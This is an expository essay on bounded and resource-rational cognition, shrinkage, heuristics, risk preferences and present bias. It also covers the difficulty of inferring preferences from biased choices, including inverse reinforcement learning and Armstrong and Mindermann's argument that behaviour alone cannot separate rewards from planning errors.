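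$$\hat{x} = 50 + k\,(m - 50), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The weight $k$ sets how far the estimate moves from the usual value towards the observation. If the two variances are equal, $k$ is ½. When the true value is 80, the observations average 80, so the estimates average 50 + ½ × 30 = 65. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, $k$ rises to 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, and the estimates average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74. Statisticians call this pull towards the usual value "shrinkage".

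When the true value is 80, the person's best estimates average 65 because the person knows only the observation, not the true value. Ordinary values are common and sometimes look large by chance, so among all the occasions on which the person observes 80, the true value averages 65. The estimates are therefore biased in an experiment that keeps presenting 80, but unbiased across all the cases that look like 80 to the person.

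Shrinkage also gives the smallest squared error on average. Suppose both variances are 400. A person who simply reports each observation has no bias and a mean squared error of 400. One who moves only halfway from 50 cuts the variance to a quarter, or 100, but adds a squared bias. For a true value of 80 the bias is −15, which gives 225 + 100 = 325. For a true value of 100 the bias is −25, and 625 + 100 = 725 is worse than 400. But values as far out as 100 are rare. Over everything the person meets, the squared bias averages

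$$(1-k)^2\,\sigma_0^2 = \tfrac14 \times 400 = 100,$$

so the total is 200, half the error of the unbiased method. Moving any other fraction of the way would do worse.

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen found this pattern in 2010 when they asked people to reproduce short intervals of time. An interval of about 0.85 seconds was the longest in one set and the shortest in another. People tended to make it too short in the first set and too long in the second, as we would expect if they were leaning towards the average of each set.

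Some perceptual biases push estimates away from common values. People see a nearly vertical line as more tilted than it is, although vertical lines are common and shrinkage should therefore make it look more upright. Lieder and Griffiths cite an explanation by Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker, in which the brain gives its limited precision mainly to the most common orientations. This makes the noise lopsided, which can push estimates away from the usual value. Limited precision can therefore produce errors in either direction, and a researcher needs to know how the brain allocates its precision to predict which.

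### Small samples

A biased rule can also be better when there is too little evidence to support a more flexible one. Suppose the average wait is 9 minutes at one café and 11 at another, and waits at each café have a variance of 16. A customer who wants to predict the wait at each could average her waits at each café separately. After $n$ visits to each, this gives unbiased estimates with variance $16/n$. Or she could ignore the difference between the cafés and average all $2n$ waits. This estimate is always biased by one minute for each café, but its variance is only $8/n$.

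The third method in the table starts from the overall average and moves a fraction of the way towards the café's own average. The table shows the best fraction for each number of visits.

| Visits to each café | Mean squared error, separate averages | One overall average | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4.8 (moves 20% of the way) |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 (moves 50%) |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 (moves 80%) |

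The rule that ignores a real difference predicts better than the rule that estimates it when there are two visits to each café, but worse when there are 32.

Gigerenzer and his collaborators use this argument to defend simple heuristics. Someone using one of these, called take-the-best, to judge which of two cities is larger goes through the clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a top football team, and stops at the first one that favours either city. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was right more often on the cases used to set up the two methods (77% to 75%), but take-the-best was right more often on new cases (71% to 68%).

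The compromise in the café example beats both extremes at every sample size, which suggests that ignoring information is rarely the best policy. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this point about heuristics in 2018, showing that some behave like Bayesian methods with an infinitely strong prior, and that methods with a moderately strong prior usually predict better. Simple rules may still be worth using because they take less effort, and because the customer needs some idea of how much cafés differ to find the right compromise.

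The samples people draw in their heads are often small as well. Suppose a light flashes green 70% of the time and red otherwise. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time. Many people guess green only about 70% of the time, so they are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. They would guess this way if they imagined the next flash once and guessed the colour they imagined. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues that one such simulation is enough when acting takes up to three times as long as simulating. More simulations are worthwhile when more is at stake, and in experiments people move towards always choosing the better option as the rewards rise.

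Someone who imagines only five outcomes, in proportion to their probabilities, will miss a disaster that has a 1% chance 95% of the time. Lieder derives a better policy in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, where the mind imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from average. If the disaster is 100 times as far from average as the ordinary outcome, it should come to mind about half the time. The mind should then correct for having imagined the disaster so often, but it can't do so completely with few simulations. This is one reason exaggerated fears might survive in a mind that could, in principle, keep its estimate of a risk separate from its decision.

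Lieder reports that people overestimate an event's frequency more when they consider the event more extreme. That fits the model, but newspapers also give more space to extreme events, so readers who remembered what they had read would make the same error.

### Risk preferences without the risk

Shrinkage may explain some choices that look like tastes for risk. Suppose a woman's sense of probability is imprecise, and she moves only 60% of the way from 50% to the figure she sees. She treats 10% as 26% and 90% as 74%. If she values gambles at their average payoff, she will pay up to $6.50 for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average. She will pay only $18.50 for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. She seems to seek risk when the odds are long and avoid it when a win is nearly certain, as prospect theory says people do, although she is indifferent to risk.

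To look for this kind of imprecision, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) asked people how much a gamble was worth to them, and then how sure they were that this figure was about right. The less sure people were, the less their valuations changed with the probability of winning. This might only mean that people who are poor with numbers are both unsure and insensitive, so the researchers also made some gambles harder to evaluate, for example by adding a second stage of chance. People became less sure, and their valuations responded even less to the probabilities. Enke and Graeber found a similar link between doubt and insensitivity in belief-updating problems and economic forecasts.

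In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea compared lotteries with versions that carried no risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing different amounts of money. A lottery paid the contents of one box picked at random, while its "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror pays $2.50 for certain, and valuing it takes only arithmetic. Yet people overvalued mirrors when few boxes held money and undervalued them when most did, often by about as much as they misvalued the lotteries. Those who made the largest errors on the mirrors also tended to show the pattern most strongly with the lotteries. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion in how people valued mirrors that included negative amounts but could not lose money overall.

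Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in 2025 that many participants had not understood the task. About three quarters got at least one comprehension question wrong. Someone who thinks that a mirror pays the contents of a random box is valuing a lottery, so it would be no surprise if they gave both the same value. Among participants who made no such mistakes, the critics found that values for the mirrors were much closer to the correct amounts, while values for the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. Careless answers are also a problem, because someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50.

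A defender of Oprea's view can reply that people who understand instructions at once are probably better at arithmetic too. Leaving out everyone else removes many of the people who find the calculation hard, and Oprea's explanation is about them. A better test would teach every participant how the mirrors pay without helping them work out the amounts. Until someone runs that test, the experiment shows that difficulty *can* produce choices that look like risk preferences, but not how much of ordinary risk-taking it accounts for.

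Gambles aren't the only problems where people respond weakly to the facts. In 2024, Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Jeffrey Yang reported more than 30 experiments on subjects that included saving, taxes and forecasting. In 93% of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to the quantities that should have mattered. This supports the idea that many biases have a common cause, but it doesn't show that people respond to their own doubts in the best possible way.

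### Measuring the price of a thought

A researcher has to know what time costs to say that a bias makes the best use of it. In the table of adjustments, stopping four units from the truth is optimal if each adjustment costs between two and four cents, and stopping 16 units away is optimal if each costs between eight and 16 cents. A researcher who knows only where people stopped can almost always find a cost per adjustment that would make their choice rational.

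Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this danger. They want researchers to measure limits independently, for example by testing how quickly people perform simple mental operations, but admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they are trying to explain. In one simulation of an older anchoring experiment, some participants had to remember a string of eight letters while they made their estimates. The model reproduced their smaller adjustments once its penalty for each adjustment rose from 0.003% to 4.58% of the penalty for an error. It is hard to believe that remembering eight letters makes each adjustment about 1,500 times as demanding.

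In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, the psychologists Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that nothing restricts what may count as a cognitive limit. Researchers can assume that memory is scarce when they model memory and that speaking takes effort when they model language, so their explanations may have little in common. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would rather use a single limit for every task, the amount of information that a mental system can carry.

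Lieder and Griffiths also say that people lose little by holding careless beliefs about subjects that hardly affect their lives, such as astronomy. That is reasonable, but it gives the theory's defenders another way to explain away errors, since they can say that people make errors about trivial things to save effort and about important things because the problems are hard.

The best tests therefore use costs that the experimenter sets. In one set of tasks, participants choose between several bets whose possible payoffs are hidden, and looking at each payoff has a known cost. A computer searched for the best strategy and found one that nobody had described before. The strategy is to look only at what each bet pays in the most probable outcome, and take the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in the kind of problem for which it is best. This is much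 stronger evidence than a model fitted to a known bias, because nobody had built the strategy to fit their choices.

The same kind of test also shows where people fall short. Lieder puts people's choices between such bets at no more than 88% of the best achievable balance between payoff and effort. For tasks that involve planning, Lieder and Griffiths put the figure at about 86%. In those tasks, people's decisions about what to consider next matched the best strategy only 55% of the time. These scores mean little unless we know how well a careless strategy would do. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for both speed and accuracy, they gather more evidence than they should.

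### The best strategy for this brain

Resource rationality compares only strategies that a human brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths suggest, for example, that the brain's basic operations include counting and recalling a memory but not applying Bayes' theorem. This might explain why people find it so hard to take base rates into account. A general shortage of computing power can't explain it, because finding the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer takes only a few multiplications and a division, which a cheap calculator can do in far less than a second. A different workable mind could have a different set of basic operations.

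Base-rate neglect could therefore be both the best a human brain can do quickly and a result of how that brain happened to be built. These two views conflict only if someone claims that *any* limited mind would make the same error. That claim is convincing for shrinkage, because every finite observer faces noise, but much less convincing for an error that a calculator avoids.

Lieder and Griffiths ask whether the limits themselves are worth having, and some may be. Firing neurons takes so much energy that only about 1% of them can be very active at the same time, and a brain that could support more would need more food. There may also be a trade-off in using the same mental machinery for several tasks, which helps people learn new tasks quickly but makes it harder to do two at once. These are plausible accounts of particular limits, but Lieder and Griffiths leave the question of what capacities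 people ought to have to future research.

These models usually take the list of operations as given. Davis points out in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that they also tend to fix how the mind represents a problem, and then look for the best way of working with that representation. But the representation can make an enormous difference, as it does when counts replace percentages, and a good theory should explain why people have one rather than another. Davis adds that closely approximating Bayes' rule is not always the best use of limited resources. Some problems are too large even for approximate methods, and sometimes a cruder rule that does not imitate Bayes' rule gets better results for the same effort.

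Lieder and Griffiths propose that psychologists call something a cognitive bias only if it violates resource rationality. The philosopher Matteo Colombo replied that they had not shown why people *ought* to meet this standard, or how far short of it someone must fall to count as irrational. The definition would also exclude some systematic errors that are worth knowing about. For example, a surveyor who hurries for good reasons and always guesses too low has made no error of reasoning, but anyone who relies on her figures needs to know that they are too low.

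### Where the explanation fits

The account works best when evidence is noisy or thinking is slow, and when people have had a long time to adapt to the problem. Judgments of length and duration meet these conditions, as do guesses from a familiar starting point. The account also explains why such errors grow when people are rushed and shrink when they can see more clearly, which simply calling the errors a flaw in the mind does not.

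Limited resources are a less helpful explanation when the right answer takes less work than the wrong one. A person offered a bet on whether Linda is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller needs only to notice that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Imagining her life and comparing it with two stereotypes takes more effort and loses money. Resemblance may come to mind automatically and be hard to override, but that difficulty would come from how human minds work rather than from the problem itself.

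Limited time, memory and precision only partly explain framing effects. If 600 people are at risk, turning "400 people will die" into "200 people will be saved" takes one subtraction. A hurried reader might sensibly skip it when little is at stake, but it is hard to argue that a choice about 600 lives isn't worth the effort. The explanation fits the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself even less well, because someone who wanted to save effort could assume that they were about as biased as everyone else.

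## How a bias misleads someone who reads preferences from choices

A bias changes what people choose, whether it comes from an accident of mental design or from a sensible way of saving effort. This is a problem for anyone who uses those choices to work out what people want. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the preference ordering that an observer infers from a person's choices.

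### What consistent shopping proves

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from prices and purchases, which anyone could record, because nobody could measure utility directly. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the observer concludes that she prefers the first.

That works only if her choices are consistent. Suppose apples cost €1 and loaves cost €2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for €10. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for €8. The next week, apples cost €2 and loaves cost €1. She buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for €10, although 2 apples and 4 loaves would have cost €8. If she always prefers more food to less, no single utility function can explain both purchases.

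Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out direct reversals like this one. But preferences can also form a longer circle, as with the woman who preferred coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. The weak axiom would also rule out these circles if the observer had seen a choice from every set of two or three options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, researchers never see that many choices, so they need a condition that covers circles of any length.

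Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the most widely used one. Let $x^t$ be the basket that a person buys at prices $p^t$. It is revealed preferred to another basket $y$ if $y$ would have cost no more:

$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y.$$

If $y$ would have cost less, $x^t$ is *strictly* revealed preferred to it. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict step.

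In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if the purchases maximise some continuous utility function that always gives a higher number to more goods. So if a record contains no forbidden circle, it contains no evidence against this kind of utility maximisation. Without the requirement that more is better, every record would be consistent with utility maximisation, because someone who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

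### Consistent choices that make a person miserable

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the purchases, but not that the shopper would be glad to have maximised it. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man whose happiness we can measure and who always picks the option that makes him least happy, perhaps because of a fault in his mental "operating system". His choices pass every test of consistency, but the ordering they reveal is the reverse of his real one. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that people who consistently sought their own suffering could also satisfy the axioms of utility theory.

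Nobody is quite like this, but the example shows that economists usually make two claims at once. The first, which a record of choices can disprove, is that a person's choices fit some ordering. The second is that this ordering matches what the person wants, and Rubinstein and Salant see no reason to take that for granted.

The second claim matters to an economist who has to choose on the man's behalf, but not to one who only wants to predict what he will buy next week. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, point out that choosing for someone else, even someone perfectly rational, also requires assuming that they would rank the options the same way if they didn't have to choose. A guest may leave the last slice of cake on the plate and still be delighted if the host gives it to her. In Köszegi and Rabin's more drastic example, a person who always picks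 cake over a painful death could, in theory, prefer the death as long as nobody offered a choice. No behaviour could rule this out, but they don't conclude that economists should give up. Every theory of choice rests on assumptions that behaviour can't test, and some of these are much more reasonable than others.

### Choices that vary at random

People are not perfectly consistent. Someone who orders tea nine times and coffee once has, strictly speaking, contradicted herself, but most of us would say she prefers tea. Economists and computer scientists therefore often use a model in which people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer.

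Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a common version called softmax. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where $U$ is the option's utility and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\alpha U_A}}{e^{\alpha U_A} + e^{\alpha U_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \alpha\,(U_A - U_B).$$

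The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\alpha U_A}$. The number $d$ is the scaled difference in utility. When $d$ is zero, the person chooses each option half the time, and when it is large and positive, they almost always choose A.

An observer can work backwards from the probability $P(A)$ that a person chooses A to find $d$, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, $P(A)/P(B)$. This is the basic idea of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. These methods handle long sequences of actions as well as single choices, but they usually treat any departure from the best action as random.

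### Salad, chips and a default

Maya eats in a canteen where the server asks every customer whether they want salad (A) or chips (B). She likes salad somewhat more, with $d = 0.85$, so she chooses it on about 70% of days:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.85}} \approx 0.70.$$

An observer who counts her lunches calculates $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ and correctly concludes that she prefers salad. The days when she has chips are noise, and a longer record gives a more accurate estimate.

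The canteen then starts serving chips to everyone who doesn't ask for salad. Maya's tastes haven't changed, but the default pulls her towards chips with a strength of 1.5 on the same scale as $d$. She now has salad on about 34% of days:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.85 - 1.5)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.65}} \approx 0.34.$$

An observer who leaves out the pull now estimates $d$ at −0.65 and concludes that she prefers chips. Watching her for longer doesn't help:

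| Lunches observed | Expected number with salad | Typical 95% range for the estimate of $d$ | True $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | −1.5 to 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 34 | −1.1 to −0.2 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 343 | −0.8 to −0.5 | 0.85 |

After 25 lunches the observer still can't tell which food Maya prefers, but after 100 he is confident in the wrong answer. Suppose he considers only two hypotheses, that she prefers chips by 0.65 or that she prefers salad by 0.65. Each lunch with chips multiplies the odds that she prefers chips by $e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9, and each lunch with salad divides them by the same amount. If he starts with even odds, 66 lunches with chips and 34 with salad leave 32 net multiplications, which raise the odds to about a billion to one. The default affects his estimate in the same way that Anna's bias affected her guesses about the sacks, and averaging doesn't remove the effect.

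How much a default misleads the observer depends on how strong the preference is. Someone with $d = 3$ would choose salad 95% of the time without the default and 82% of the time with it, so the observer would get the ranking right but underestimate the strength of the preference. The observer would get the ranking wrong only if the default's pull were stronger than the preference.

Part of the pull may be a preference. If Maya hates holding up the queue, she really would rather eat chips than ask for salad. The observer would be right about that but still wrong about which food she likes. He could correct for the pull if he knew its size, but he can't infer that from the list of lunches.

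### A hundred dollars now or a little more tomorrow

Some biases depend on when a person chooses. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes, leads people to abandon their own earlier plans. For example, someone might take $100 now rather than $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

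Discounting the future doesn't cause this reversal by itself. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of an outcome by the same fraction $\delta$ for each day of delay. If she prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, then $100 > 110\,\delta$. Multiplying both sides by $\delta^{30}$ gives $100\,\delta^{30} > 110\,\delta^{31}$, so she also prefers the \$100 when both payments are 30 days further off.

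A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of an outcome by $1 + kt$, where $t$ is the delay in days and $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, the two pairs look like this:

| | $100 | $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| First payment today | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| First payment in 30 days | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |

A person with $k = 1$ is extremely impatient, but the reversal occurs for any $k$ above 0.1. One day of delay matters a great deal when she could have the money now, and very little when both payments are a month away. With $k = 1$, she sticks to her plan until the $100 is less than nine days off.

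Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed hyperbolic discounting, according to O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Present Bias* (2015). Economists mostly use a simpler rule that multiplies everything in the future by an additional factor $\beta$, which is less than 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, there is no other discounting, and someone can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. She takes the $100, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $88 to her today. If both payments are thirty days later, the factor applies to both, so she compares $80 with $88 and prefers the larger payment. Under this rule, she switches to the smaller payment only when it is available immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is closer to the psychology, but acknowledge that few studies have compared the two rules directly.

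Their best argument for present bias relies on impatience over a single day rather than on preference reversals. Suppose Johnny cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would care roughly 40 times more about today than about the same day next year, since $0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$. Nobody is that impatient, so even slight impatience over a single day is hard to explain without present bias.

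The choice between $100 and $110 is better as an illustration than as an experiment. Present bias is about when people enjoy or suffer something, and people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings can take the larger payment and still buy dinner tonight. Someone who takes the $100 may do so because she doesn't trust the experimenter to pay tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer experiments in which people choose when to do unpleasant work, and they cite one by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found present bias for work but not for money.

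Someone who reads preferences from choices can be badly misled if all the choices have the same timing. A household may borrow on a credit card to pay for this month's spending while saving for retirement. An observer who saw only the card statements would think the household cares little about the future, while one who saw only the pension statements would think the opposite.

### Whether people see it coming

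A person with present bias is naive if she assumes that her future self will want what she wants now, and sophisticated if she predicts her future choices correctly and plans around them. The economist Robert Strotz introduced the distinction in 1956. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that a naive person can announce hundreds of times that she will start her diet tomorrow, whereas a sophisticated person would stop believing it. The sophisticated person might instead keep no biscuits in the house.

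Sophisticated and naive people are hard to tell apart by their purchases. Some people regularly buy snacks in small packets, although large ones are cheaper per gram. They may be sophisticated and pay the higher price to stop themselves from eating too much at home, or they may be naive and wrongly predict, every time they shop, that they won't want many snacks that week.

An observer can also easily see present bias where there is none. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in how much they like cigarettes, what they pay for them and how many of their friends smoked when they were young than from differences in present bias. Attributing all smoking to weakness of will can therefore be as wrong as attributing it all to enjoyment.

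### Alice and Beth go to lunch

Evans and colleagues wanted a method that could consider all these explanations together, so they built a computer model of an agent that walks around a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two identical branches of a Donut Store, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, and D2 is on the shortest route to the cafe.

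Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe, but turns off just before she gets there and eats a donut at D2. Her walk makes sense if she is naive, meaning that she set out for the cafe without foreseeing that she would give in when she got close to the donuts. Her preferences alone don't explain it well, because D1 was closer if she wanted a donut, and she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe.

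Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She expects to give in if she passes D2, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Each meal in the model has one utility on arrival and another a step later. Let a donut be worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a meal at the cafe 2 and then 12. The totals are 4 and 14, so the cafe is much better overall. With $k = 1$ and D2 four steps from the start, D1 three steps and the cafe six steps, the agent values them as follows:

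| Where the agent is | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | D2: 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.0; D1: 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | 2/7 + 12/8 ≈ 1.8 |
| At the door of D2 | 10 − 6/2 = 7 | 2/3 + 12/4 ≈ 3.7 |

Alice leaves for the cafe because it has the highest value at the start, 1.8. She stops at D2 because, once she is there, stopping is worth 7 to her and continuing to the cafe is worth only 3.7. Beth knows that she would end up with a donut on the shortest route, which makes that route worth 1.0 to her. If the longer route takes eight steps, it makes the cafe worth 2/9 + 12/10 ≈ 1.4 to her, which is more than the shortest route and slightly more than going straight to D1.

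The observer has to work in the other direction, from the walk to the tastes. Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by five things: its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its impatience $k$ and its reliability $\alpha$. Writing $\theta$ for all five together, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

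A program calculates how likely each possible agent would be to take the observed walk and weights the agents by that likelihood. Before the walk, it treats all values within set limits as equally likely.

Two explanations fit Alice's walk well. Either she chooses very erratically, or she is naive and likes the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to have resisted them. If the Noodle Shop on Beth's route is closed and the observer doesn't know whether she knew that, her walk has an extra possible explanation, which is that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

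Over three lunches, the same agent eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. Counting these choices would suggest a preference for donuts. A model without present bias gives the same result, and can explain the trip to the cafe only as random error. The full model, which allows for present bias, gives a probability of 0.59, give or take 0.05, that the agent prefers the cafe.

The reason is that the agent reached the cafe by Beth's long detour. Someone who liked donuts best would have no reason to walk so far to avoid them, but someone who preferred the cafe might well eat donuts on days when she couldn't avoid passing the shop. One lunch at the cafe can therefore be stronger evidence than two lunches of donuts. The probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how likely the agent is assumed to be to behave erratically. It rose when Evans and colleagues started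 with a lower probability of high noise.

The model also covers only the biases that its designers put into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) argues that nobody has a complete list. If the agent took the detour because she had quarrelled with the owner of the Donut Store, the model would have to attribute the detour to some other cause.

### What human judges made of it

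Alice and Beth are imaginary, so nobody can check the model against what they really like. Evans and colleagues instead compared it with the judgments of ordinary people, reasoning that we all have a lot of practice working out what others want.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. Wanting a change, liking donuts and enjoying a long walk all got lower ratings. However, participants only had to recognise a good explanation, and the earlier lunches made a simple love of donuts less likely.

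In the second experiment, people saw no earlier lunches, didn't know what the agent believed, and wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned temptation, but less often than false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Some thought that Alice hadn't known about the closer Donut Store, or liked the second one better. The model ranked the explanations in much the same way, because present bias produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

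In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged what the agent preferred. The cafe got 54%, plus or minus 7 points, compared with the model's 59%. That range includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that people favour the cafe. But it is strong evidence against the idea that people assume an agent likes best whatever it chooses most often, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts.

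Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences are natural, but not that they are correct, because people may share a mistaken theory of each other's behaviour. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for future work.

### Wrong beliefs, broken plans and unread files

A person's choice can fail to match her preference because she believes something false, plans badly, or doesn't look at all the options.

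False beliefs are the most familiar reason that choices mislead about preferences. A man who orders soup because he thinks the fish has run out may like fish much more than soup. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. Biases can also produce false beliefs. Köszegi and Rabin describe someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row. Offered a bet on the next toss, she chooses to get blueberries if it is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the reverse. After six tails, she chooses the reverse.

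Suppose a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a woman must choose between two bets on the next flip. She picks the one that gives her blueberries on tails and another berry on heads, over the one that swaps the berries. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds learns nothing about which berry she prefers, because each bet gives her an even chance of either. But if she commits the gambler's fallacy, she thinks tails is more likely after six heads, so she must like blueberries more.

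Köszegi and Rabin suggest testing for the gambler's fallacy by letting a person bet on the next toss of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins it with probability 0.55, so her overall chance of winning is 22.5% with tails and 27.5% with heads. If she still picks tails, she either believes tails is more likely or has a strange fondness for betting on it, and the first explanation is far more plausible.

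Biased planning can mislead an observer even when the person knows all the facts about her options. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to get up early when she sets her alarm in the evening, but wants to stay in bed when it rings. An observer who sees only the first choice will think that she values an early start, while one who sees her turn the alarm off will think that she values sleep. A smoker who smokes every day and regrets it is a harder case, because a model that predicts her next cigarette perfectly may still be wrong about what she values. Whether she has a single true preference is a separate question. Biased planning can also involve a false belief, since a naive person is wrong about her own future behaviour.

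Limited attention is the easiest cause to overlook. Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and chooses the top one without reading either. An observer who sees the employer choose Abbott over Baker would conclude that the employer prefers Abbott. If the files always arrive in alphabetical order, the employer will also choose Baker over Clark and Abbott over Clark, so the choices will pass every test for a preference ordering even though they reflect only alphabetical order.

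The same thing can happen when an online shopper buys the first product that is good enough, as Simon's house seller took the first acceptable offer. A company that records only what was on sale and what each customer bought will mistake the effect of being at the top of the page for popularity. Rubinstein and Salant recommend also recording the order of the options, which is often as easy to observe as the choice. If the pile of files were reversed, the employer would start choosing Clark over Abbott, which would show that the order affects the choice.

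## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

An employer who always picks the top file will change his choice if someone reverses the pile. Tests like this can expose a particular bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of such tests would separate everything a person wants from every mistake they make, even if we knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

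### Planners and reward functions

Their model has three parts. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. A policy $\pi$ is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner $p$ is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. An unbiased person's planner always finds the actions with the highest total reward, while the planner of someone with present bias gives too much weight to the next few minutes.

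The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$, but doesn't know $p$ either. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. It could be any number except zero, because dividing 12 by it always gives a second number that works.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that follows the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. This planner produces $\pi$ from every reward function, so knowing $\pi$ rules none of them out.

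Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder problems. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what a person prefers, so an observer can't detect it and doesn't need to. An observer may also be unsure what a rational person wants after watching her in one setting, but can find out by watching her in enough others, though only because the observer knows she is rational.

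### Five accounts of Maya's lunch

Suppose that Maya, the canteen customer, were perfectly predictable. When the server asks what she wants, she always takes salad. When chips are the default, she always takes chips. Here are five accounts of her:

| Account | Reward for salad | Reward for chips | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 if asked, 0 if chips are the default | 0 if asked, 1 if chips are the default | Takes the food with the higher reward |
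| Perverse | −1 if asked, 0 if chips are the default | 0 if asked, −1 if chips are the default | Takes the food with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards: takes salad if asked, chips if they are the default |
| Biased, likes salad | 1 | 0 | Takes the food with the higher reward if asked, the default otherwise |
| Biased and perverse, likes chips | −1 | 0 | Takes the food with the lower reward if asked, the default otherwise |

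Most people would pick the fourth row, but all five accounts predict exactly the same lunches, so no further lunch will favour one over another. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. To use it, the observer needs to know how probable Maya's behaviour would be if she had a particular reward function, and that depends on her planner:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The last term is how probable each planner was before anyone saw her eat, which can't be worked out from her lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

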